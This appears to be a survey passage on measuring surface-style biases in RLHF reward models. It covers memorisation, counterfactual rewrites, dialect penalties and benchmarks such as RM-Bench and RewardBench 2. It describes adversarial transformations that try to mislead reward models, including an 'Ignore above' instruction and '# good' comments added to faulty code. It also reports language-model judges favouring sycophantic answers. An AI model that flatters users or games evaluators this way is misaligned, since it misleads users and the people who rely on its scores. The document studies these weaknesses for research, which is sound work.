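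The second reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it had been trained on this data set. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Revel and colleagues infer that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes conflicts with the labelers' choices, but labeling mistakes would produce the same pattern.

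### What reward models memorise

A regression on scores doesn't distinguish between a rule that a reward model applies generally and a fact about one training pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use two data sets to separate them. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked with chatbots and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The first answers in each conversation came from a pool of 21 models. In the English part of Community Alignment ("Community"), about 770 people picked the best of four answers written by a single model. PRISM yields 57,900 preference pairs and Community 137,000.

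The researchers trained the same reward model, built on the small language model Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of each data set. They assigned whole users to subsets, so that all of a user's pairs appear in 20 subsets and are missing from the other five. For every pair they calculated the average probability that the reward models gave to the user's actual choice, first for the 20 that had trained on the pair and then for the five that had not. The difference is the memorisation score:

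$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.05, and the reward model would have predicted the choice without training on that pair. If they are 0.95 and 0.35, the score is 0.60, and the reward model would have predicted the wrong answer if trained only on the other pairs.

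The researchers trained for three passes over the data to produce enough memorisation to study. Accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one pass, and the extra passes lowered it from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. A reward model trained for fewer passes would probably memorise less.

They then measured 84 features of each answer, added information about users and chatbots, and trained a small neural network to predict the averages and the memorisation score from the differences within each pair. The features explained between a third and just under two thirds of the variation. They used Shapley values, a standard attribution method, to divide each prediction among the features. The table gives the average size of the contribution from each of five feature groups in PRISM.

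| Feature group | Pairs in training | Held-out pairs | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The identity of the chatbot matters most, although the reward models could infer it only from the text. Their average scores for the 21 chatbots closely followed the users' ratings. When a user chose the answer of a generally less popular chatbot, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as a shortcut specific to the data set. The shortcut may be partly justified, because a popular chatbot presumably gives better answers on average. But a reward model that relies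 on a chatbot's usual style will miss its bad answers.

One model wrote all the answers in Community, so chatbot identity can't affect the results there. The reward models still did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these users joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the result to how the data set was assembled. But the less-educated users and the second-round recruits overlap so heavily that a real difference in preferences would produce the same result.

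The second row of the table concerns what Verhoeven and colleagues call misallocated memorisation. Pairs with a large gap between the user's ratings gained most from being in the training data. For held-out pairs, the gap made little difference unless it was extreme. In their view, a good reward model would use general rules for clear cases and memorise only the difficult ones.

Two things weaken this finding. For PRISM, the researchers built the rating gap into the training loss, which directly encourages larger score differences on pairs with larger gaps. They didn't do this for Community, but an estimated gap was still the strongest predictor of the memorisation score there. The ideal is also debatable when a user rates two answers 51 and 50, because that choice is nearly random and memorising it would be of little use elsewhere.

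Length and complexity show the opposite pattern, contributing more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs. The reward models usually predicted the choice correctly when the user preferred the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise the pairs in which the user preferred the simpler one. The pairs that the models learned in training but predicted poorly when held out often had a short chosen answer, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalised to answers that complied with the request and memorised the cases in which a user preferred a refusal.

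This fits the regression in the previous section, where a reward model gives length more weight as its reading of the content gets worse. The model can use memorised labels for training pairs, but for unseen pairs it has only an imperfect reading of the content and whatever correlates with quality, including length.

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM study with a reward model three times as large and fewer training runs, and the same feature groups ranked highest. Both models are small by current standards, and each held-out average in the main study comes from only five runs.

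### An automatic search for surface cues

The studies so far depend on a list of features that someone chose in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose the list. The model reads examples without their labels and writes each suspected cue as a short program that returns true or false, such as a test for more than 300 words. The programs run on all the data, and a statistical test identifies cues that are more common among chosen or among rejected answers. *UNMASK* keeps a cue only if it passes again on a separate part of the data, after a correction for the number of cues tested.

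Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to each of the six parts of RewardBench 2. The table lists some of the cues that survived. The odds ratio is the odds of the outcome for answers with the cue divided by the odds for answers without it. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Part of the benchmark | Cue | Outcome | Odds ratio | Rate with cue | Rate without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
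| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Safety | apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | markdown headings | chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 72% |

The rejection rates for answers with a cue are misleading on their own, because most parts of RewardBench 2 contain three rejected answers for each chosen one. A cue that predicts rejection 82% of the time may be only slightly better than guessing "rejected" every time. Comparing these rates with those for answers that lack the cue is more informative, and in Focus the difference is large.

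Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on this data, so they go too far in saying that the search recovers known biases of reward models, including the link between length and reward. In Focus and Ties, longer answers are also more likely to be rejected, which is the reverse of the usual bias. The cues describe the benchmark rather than reward models. On Focus, a reward model that scored short answers higher would gain an advantage, and one with the common preference for length would lose points.

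Some of the cues are also closely tied to content. In the Safety part, an apology often accompanies a refusal, which may be the correct response. In Ties, the names of the Harry Potter houses predict that an answer is chosen, presumably because they answer one of the questions. In the part that tests precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed cues survived. Either that part has no general surface cue, or its cues are too complicated for a short program to detect.

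### Correlation in the data and use by the model

A cue can be strongly associated with the labels without affecting a model trained on them. Ravuru and Srivastava show this with text classifiers, using a further test included in UNMASK. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, they found ten cues in the training data, edited examples to remove them, and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the cues, while its successor RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. On two sets of film reviews, removing strongly predictive words such as "superb" while keeping the sentiment had almost no effect on BERT.

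Working from a reward model's own scores avoids this problem but leaves another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the weights in the best linear fit to its scores. For a single feature φ this is

$$g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]}$$

where the averages run over a fixed set of test answers, the audit distribution. They point out that *g* depends on that set as well as on the reward model. Take a reward model whose score equals the information in an answer, and put both score and length on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Its reliance on length is 0.6 if the correlation between information and length in the test set is 0.6, and −0.3 if the correlation is −0.3. The reward model is the same in both cases, and length has no effect on its score in either.

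Controlling for information in the regression would correct this example, but only because the example measures information perfectly. For real answers, researchers have word counts, labels from other language models and estimates of entropy, and anything these miss can still appear as an effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues note that length can reflect several influences at once. A regression can establish that high scores and bold text occur together, but to find out whether bold text alone changes the score, a researcher needs the same answer with and without it.

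## Experiments that rewrite an answer without changing its meaning

A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. Since the prompt and the content stay the same, the difference between their scores estimates the effect of that attribute, and a researcher doesn't have to measure the other attributes that usually accompany it.

### Scoring two versions of one answer

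Let *y*(1) be the version of an answer with the attribute and *y*(0) the version without it. The average effect over a set of prompts and answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use this average in *RATE* to measure how reward models respond to attributes such as length and sentiment. They warn that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. For example, headings might lower the score of a one-line answer and raise the score of a long guide, so the two effects could average close to zero. An average of zero is therefore a weaker result than counterfactual invariance, which requires a difference of zero for every pair.

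A short program can strip out bold markers, but changing tone or length requires rewording the answer. Researchers mostly use language models for this, which are cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Pairs of answers that differ in style but not in meaning can also serve as training data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, uses answers of different lengths with similar content.

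### Changing both answers in a preference pair

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It groups them into three families: controlled changes that follow a fixed template, naturalistic changes that imitate the noise in real input, and changes specific to code, mathematics or safety. The table gives two examples of each.

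| Family | Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Punctuation spaces | puts a space on each side of every punctuation mark |
| Controlled | Ignore above | places the chosen answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase | has Llama 3 70B reword the prompt and both answers |
| Naturalistic | Keyboard typos | replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 30% of words ("pcean" for "ocean") |
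| Domain-specific | Code minification | renames variables and removes spaces without changing what the program does |
| Domain-specific | Swapped format | exchanges the ways in which a right and a wrong math solution present the final answer |

Adding ten quotation marks to each side of an answer doesn't change its meaning but makes it uglier, so a lower score could be reasonable. Wu and colleagues therefore compare rankings instead of raw scores. They measure *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, before and after a transformation. If both answers get the same quotation marks, any reasonable penalty should apply to both and leave their order unchanged.

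They tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench ranking, and accuracy fell across model types and sizes. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first among the seven under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some transformations barely affected the rankings but changed the scores drastically. This could matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of a score matters as well as its order.

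Wu and colleagues also trained a standard reward model on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated conversations, as a baseline for a version trained to give paraphrases similar scores. The baseline's results show how much of the loss comes from paraphrasing.

| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | Accuracy after transformations | Points lost to paraphrasing | Points lost to other transformations |
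|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

On Chat Hard, where the answers differ more subtly, accuracy after the transformations is close to the 50% expected from guessing. In many of the tests on the ten leading models, it fell below 50%, mostly under the more adversarial transformations. Accuracy below 50% means that something in the transformed text systematically favours the wrong answer. For example, one adversarial transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code and "# good" to every line of faulty code. A reward model that relied on these comments would rank nearly every such pair wrongly.

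The swapped-format test gives the clearest evidence that reward models rely on a surface cue. In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case, although the mathematics had not changed. The original score had therefore overstated how well that reward model could judge a solution.

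Other transformations test something other than sensitivity to style. One encodes the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so a reward model that fails may be unable to decode it. "Ignore above" tests whether a reward model can disregard text in the prompt. An average over all 28 transformations therefore mixes sensitivity to style with poor decoding and susceptibility to distraction. The ranking measure also misses biases that change both answers' scores equally. If a reward model gives every quoted answer an extra point, adding quotation marks to both answers doesn't change their ranking. Detecting such a bias requires comparing an answer with its altered version.

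### Rewriting an answer twice

When researchers ask a language model to change one attribute of an answer, it rarely changes only that attribute. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. If they compared an original containing typos with its rewrite, they would count the effect of the corrections as part of the attribute's effect.

Their method, RATE, has the language model rewrite the rewrite, returning the attribute to its original value. It then compares the two rewrites, not the original. Since the language model wrote both, they should share its habits of spelling and layout.

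Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The table uses FsfairX's scores for two reviews, one with typos in 30% of its words and one with none added. Each estimate is the score of a version that begins with a vowel minus that of one that begins with a consonant.

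| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | vowel, −7.6 | consonant, −5.6 | vowel, −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Without typos | consonant, −5.2 | vowel, −5.2 | consonant, −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

Comparing the two original reviews would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. The single rewrite still gives an average drop of 1.0, because it compares a misspelled review with a corrected one. The double rewrite compares two corrected reviews and shows almost no effect. In the second review, rewriting changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", but this error has little influence on the double-rewrite difference because it appears in both rewritten versions.

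In the full experiment, Reber and colleagues gradually increased the share of misspelled words. The estimates from originals and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The algebra behind the cancellation is short. Suppose that a score is the sum of *A*, which depends on the attribute and on whatever the language model leaves alone, and *B*, which depends on things it may disturb, such as spelling. For an original answer that has the attribute, the two comparisons are

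$$\text{single: } \; A(1) - A(0) + B_{\text{original}} - B_{\text{rewritten}}$$

$$\text{double: } \; A(1) - A(0) + B_{\text{rewritten twice}} - B_{\text{rewritten once}}$$

The last two terms of the double comparison cancel on average if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on whether the language model adds or removes the attribute, and if their influence on the score does not depend on the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is unbiased under these two assumptions.

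Length can easily break the first one. Suppose that a reward model gives no points for length but 0.5 for each relevant fact. If the language model adds one fact whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens it, the double rewrite will produce a length effect of 0.5. A third or fourth rewrite would not help, because each would still change the number of facts along with the length.

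Even so, correcting for tidying greatly changes measurements of length bias. Reber and colleagues report scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit. When each original is compared with its rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight pairs, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewritten versions are compared, the longer one scores higher in five of the eight pairs, and the average lead falls to 0.002. Most of the apparent reward for length in this small sample comes from other changes that GPT-4o made.

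In Reber and colleagues' larger tests on leading reward models, simple comparisons between long and short answers also gave much larger length effects than RATE did. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined OffsetBias, a reward model designed to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias. They estimated that it had improved less on length than the simple comparison implied, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

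### Five attributes, with people as the baseline

A score difference shows that a reward model responds to an attribute, but people may respond to it too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human choices on the same counterfactual pairs. They studied five attributes:

- length, or saying the same thing in more words
- structure, such as lists in place of prose
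- jargon
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, or many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

The experiment used 100 queries for each attribute. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy queries were generated to state an opinion, and the vagueness queries were research questions about language processing. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen the attribute, and then rewrote the result to reduce it. As in RATE, the two rewritten versions were compared with each other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict was taken as the human preference.

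The next table shows how often the version with more of the attribute won. The reward model figures are averages over four models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

| Attribute | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | below the human rate | about 50% |

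In the jargon row, reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, while people chose it only about a fifth of the time. Without the human baseline, the reward models would appear to have no bias towards jargon. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, a fairly mild preference that is compatible with the small effects Reber and colleagues measured. That is still well above the human rate, since people usually preferred the shorter version when the two said much the same thing.

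Bharadwaj and colleagues also measure how often a reward model's choice conflicted with the human majority, which they call *miscalibration*. It averaged 39.4% across the five attributes. This figure needs careful interpretation because it depends on how one-sided the choices are. Two judges who each independently picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The actual disagreement on structure was 12.6%, so most of the apparent agreement comes from a shared preference for lists. For jargon, independent choices at the rates in the table would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs, and the reported figure was above 50%. There is therefore no sign that the reward models distinguished the uses of jargon people would accept from those they would not.

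Three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their biases differed from those of scalar reward models, so a bias measured in a scalar reward model may be absent, or much stronger, when a general language model is the judge.

To trace the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, labelers had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, probably because technical terms often accompany expertise in ordinary answers but mostly make the rewritten ones harder to understand. A reward model trained on ordinary answers could learn to value the terms themselves, as in the regression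 example, where length gained weight even though it didn't affect quality. The two sets also had different answers, queries and raters, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

With about 90 decided pairs for each attribute, the human rate for length is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, much less than the 26-point gap. Individual verdicts are less reliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, so the score of 71.9% for length implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of those pairs. For vagueness the implied figure is 57%, but the researchers rated those pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge, and they knew what the study was about.

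### Dialect and the choice of a neutral version

Researchers usually treat one version in a counterfactual pair as ordinary and the other as altered. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied a case where that distinction is disputed. They compared African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with what they call White Mainstream English (WME). Other researchers call the second variety Standard American English, a name that implies white Americans' usage is the norm.

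Mire and colleagues removed the programming questions from RewardBench and translated the remaining 1,843 examples into African American Language (AAL). They applied ten grammar rules, then ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For instance, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They ran three tests on 17 reward models.

The first test measured whether 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher when the prompt and both answers were in AAL. Accuracy fell for all of them, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. On the PIN question, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when the text was in WME, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when it was in AAL.

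The second test compared the scores of the same answer in the two varieties. All 17 reward models scored the WME version higher, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, and four of the models exceeded 0.8. In the third test, the researchers also switched the prompt between the two varieties. Every reward model scored a WME answer above an AAL one even when the prompt was in AAL. Training on these scores would reward a policy for answering AAL speakers in WME.

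Results on text by human writers were much less consistent. Mire and colleagues took 2,365 pairs from earlier research, mostly tweets in AAL with WME versions by human translators. Six reward models scored the WME versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results partly to the tweets, which are unlike chatbot answers and came without prompts.

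Translation may also contribute, which is the same concern that led Reber and colleagues to rewrite twice. In the RewardBench pairs, only the AAL version had been through a translation program. AAL speakers had earlier rated text produced with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so part of AAL's lower reward score may be a penalty for awkward writing. In the human-written pairs, the WME version was usually the translation, so any traces of translation would lower the WME score instead. Translating the AAL answers back into WME and comparing the two machine-translated versions would help separate the effect of dialect from that of awkwardness. Until someone does this, the evidence for a general penalty on AAL is suggestive but not conclusive.

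The study still shows that many tests of surface features assume departures from standard English are errors. Wu and colleagues treat missing and altered letters as noise, and in the film review example FsfairX deducted two points for a text full of typos. But leaving out "is" can be a mistake in WME and correct grammar in AAL. A reward model that penalises the omission as an error in both cases applies one group's standard to another group's writing, and a labeler who doesn't know the dialect may do the same.

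Equal scores for both varieties may not be the right goal either. A user who writes in AAL may want a reply in AAL, or may find such a reply false or patronising when it comes from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy than one that used Standard American English. They argue that AAL speakers should have a decisive say in how such systems write.

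### When a changed score is justified

Few rewrites preserve meaning exactly, and some published ones clearly change it. In one of Reber and colleagues' sentiment tests, an answer listing what a criminal justice degree enables graduates to do was rewritten negatively to list what the degree leaves them unable to do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. In another, a list of "popular" vegetables became a list of "unpopular" ones, and the score fell from 0.109 to 0.090. A good reward model should lower its score in both cases because the answers have become false. A second rewrite doesn't solve the problem, because only one of the two versions compared contains the false statement.

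The difficulty is greatest for attributes that are partly content. To make an answer vague, Bharadwaj and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to touch on many aspects of a topic without giving enough detail about them. The vague version therefore contains less specific information, so the rewrite does not keep acceptability the same. A reward model that prefers the vague version still makes a mistake, but the mistake is overlooking missing content.

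Sometimes the attribute doesn't apply to the answer. When Reber and colleagues asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite mentioned clothes that were "annoyingly the same size." They therefore read samples of the rewrites and use only data sets where the attribute makes sense. They acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality remains subjective.

Automatic checks catch only some changes in meaning. For some transformations, Wu and colleagues require the new text to score at least 0.7 for similarity to the original, using a program that compares the meanings of sentences. One of these transformations deletes a random word. If that word is "not", the new text may pass the check while stating the opposite.

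Some edits are much less likely to change an answer's meaning. Minifying code leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, swapping the format of two final answers leaves the mathematics intact, and a concise and a verbose solution to an arithmetic problem can be checked for the same result. A difference in meaning can't easily justify a score change after one of these edits, though a difference in readability might. For edits to tone, length and jargon, human choices on the same pairs are a better guide to whether a score change is justified, because people see whatever else the rewrite changed. If people mark the rewritten answer down as much as the reward model does, the rewrite may well have made it worse.

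These experiments measure the effect of a style in reward points. A preferred style can put a wrong answer ahead of a right one only if it adds more points than the reward model deducts for the error.

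## Benchmarks that set correctness against style

To distinguish a reward model that rewards correctness from one that rewards length, a benchmark must include pairs in which the wrong answer has the style that reward models tend to prefer. RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench include such pairs. Two other benchmarks test related abilities. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model treats equally good answers alike, and RMGAP tests whether it rewards a style when the user asks for it.

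### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers induced it to insert factual errors, and human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, the researchers used unit tests and known solutions to sort GPT-4o's answers into right and wrong. Since the same language model usually wrote both answers, a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

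GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Concise chat answers average 40 tokens, and the detailed versions average between 350 and 490. Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows how often FsfairX, the reward model in the autumn leaves example, scored the right chat answer higher than the wrong one.

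| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Right, detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Right, detailed with markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

Liu and colleagues average these cells in three groups:

- *easy accuracy* covers the cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style (93.3% for FsfairX)
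- *normal accuracy* covers the diagonal, where the styles match (72.1%)
- *hard accuracy* covers the cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (18.6%).

A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three. One whose judgments depended only on style would score 100%, 50% and 0%. On chat prompts, FsfairX is closer to that pattern than to a perfect score.

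FsfairX scored a detailed wrong answer above a concise right one 96% of the time. Markdown had a smaller effect. When both answers were detailed, the model scored a wrong answer with markdown above a right one in plain text almost exactly half the time, so the markdown raised the score about as much as the errors lowered it.

Some of the losses on length may be defensible. A user who wants an explanation could find a 40-token answer too short and prefer a 400-token answer with one small mistake, but the benchmark counts any factual error as worse than any omission. The comparisons between detailed answers with and without markdown largely avoid this problem, because GPT-4o was told to remove the markup without changing the content.

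A second example shows how little a reward model may deduct for an error. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the false sentence's score to 4.66.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models across all four subjects. These four were among the best:

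| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% | 69.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the accuracy of leading reward models when style interferes. That is the score of Skywork, the model with the best average, and Nemotron scored almost ten points higher. The difference doesn't show in the average because Skywork's higher accuracy on easy pairs offsets its lower accuracy on hard ones. Hard accuracy is therefore the more useful comparison for a developer concerned about style overriding correctness.

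Scores have since risen a lot. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a web page that collects published results, lists a later Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, at 96%. The listing is second-hand and gives no breakdown, but an average of 96% means the hard accuracy is at least 88%, because the easy and normal scores can't exceed 100%. RM-Bench is still in use, and is one of five tests in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). But its prompts have been public since 2024, so developers can choose training data and settings that do well on them.

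### Adding one surface feature to the worse answer

RM-Bench covers only length and markdown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests 12 biases, seven of which concern superficial quality. The earlier EvalBiasBench, from *OffsetBias* (2024), covers six biases with 80 handmade cases.

For each bias, Zhou and colleagues took 500 answer pairs with human labels from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public data set. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the new pair, and the researchers kept it only if the verdict still matched the human label. In every test except the length test, they also excluded pairs whose worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

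Their measure is the *bias sensitivity rate*:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs ranked correctly before the rewrite}}$$

Excluding pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly from the start is meant to separate style bias from mistakes about the subject matter. For example, a reward model that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may do so for reasons unrelated to style.

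The table compares two scalar reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. "Skywork V2" is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the "RB2 model" is one Malik and colleagues trained while developing RewardBench 2.

| Subset | Pairs | What the worse answer gains | BSR, Skywork V2 | BSR, RB2 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 291 | more words | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| Authority | 380 | citations or references | 3.6% | 6.3% |
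| Beauty | 304 | attractive formatting | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| Assertiveness | 351 | a confident tone | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Sycophancy | 295 | agreement with the user, or flattery | 13.7% | 19.8% |
| Sentiment | 397 | an emotional tone | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Concreteness | 362 | figures and technical terms | 7.9% | 18.9% |

The two reward models were about equally accurate on the original pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but the RB2 model was more sensitive to all seven features. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily style can change a ranking. Length and formatting had large effects on both models, while invented authority had little effect.

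The BSR probably overstates the bias of the better models, because it counts changes in only one direction. Across these seven tests and two on gender and race, rewriting made 288 of Skywork V2's correct rankings wrong and 243 of its wrong rankings correct, a net loss of 45 pairs out of 3,004 (p = 0.056). Some flips must come from the rewriting itself or from the filter, which favours pairs that a strong judge finds clear. A control rewrite that left the feature alone would show how many. When GPT-3.5-Turbo acted as a judge, rewriting made 1,087 correct rankings wrong and 118 wrong rankings correct across all 12 tests, which leaves little doubt that it lowered accuracy overall.

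The filter can also hide a bias. If attractive formatting misled Gemini 2.5 Pro as well, the pair dropped out of the benchmark.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a similar contrast to test language models as judges. It adds LaTeX equations and step headings to wrong answers and leaves right answers in plain text. A test made up only of such pairs corresponds to the hard cells of RM-Bench. A judge that disliked formatting would score high on it, but the easy cells would reveal this bias.

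### Prompts with several right answers

In five of the six parts of RewardBench 2, a reward model gets a prompt right if it scores one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. They collected answers from 20 language models, partly because they had found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they are built on. But in the part on precise instructions, all four answers to a prompt come from one language model, so they are similar in general quality and differ mainly in whether they follow the instruction.

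The Ties part measures arbitrary preferences directly. It has 102 handwritten prompts and applies the two conditions that the Canberra scores failed. With *c* for any correct answer and *w* for any wrong one, the order condition is

$$\min_c r(x,c) > \max_w r(x,w)$$

and the margin condition is

$$\min_c r(x,c) - \max_w r(x,w) \;>\; \max_c r(x,c) - \min_c r(x,c)$$

Suppose a reward model scores three correct colours of the rainbow at 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1, and two wrong answers at 0.6 and −0.2. The lowest correct score is above the highest wrong one, so the model meets the order condition. The gap between them is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, but the correct answers are spread over 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9, so the model fails the margin condition. Its scores depend more on which colour an answer names than on whether that colour is in the rainbow. If the third colour scored 1.4, the gap would be 0.8 and the spread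 0.6, and the model would meet both conditions.

Any reward model that meets the margin condition also meets the order condition, because the spread can't be negative. Neither result depends on the zero point or the scale of the scores, so the test is fair across reward models.

The margin condition is harder to meet when a prompt has more correct answers. If their scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 2.4 times as large for seven answers as for two.

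The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results, so the example above earns partial credit. The amount can't be calculated from the published rule, because neither Malik and colleagues' paper nor the benchmark's description on Hugging Face gives the weights.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average over all six parts in the first results, at 77.2%. Wizwand now lists the later Skywork model at 86.5%. Models with similar averages can score very differently on Ties. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 76.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 75.4%, but on Ties they scored 88.3 and 67.2.

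The starting language model also affects scores on Ties. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models on the same combined preference data. The best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, scored 60.6, compared with 76.4 for the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 87.6 for the best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The starting model must account for much of the difference, though 102 prompts are too few for a precise comparison.

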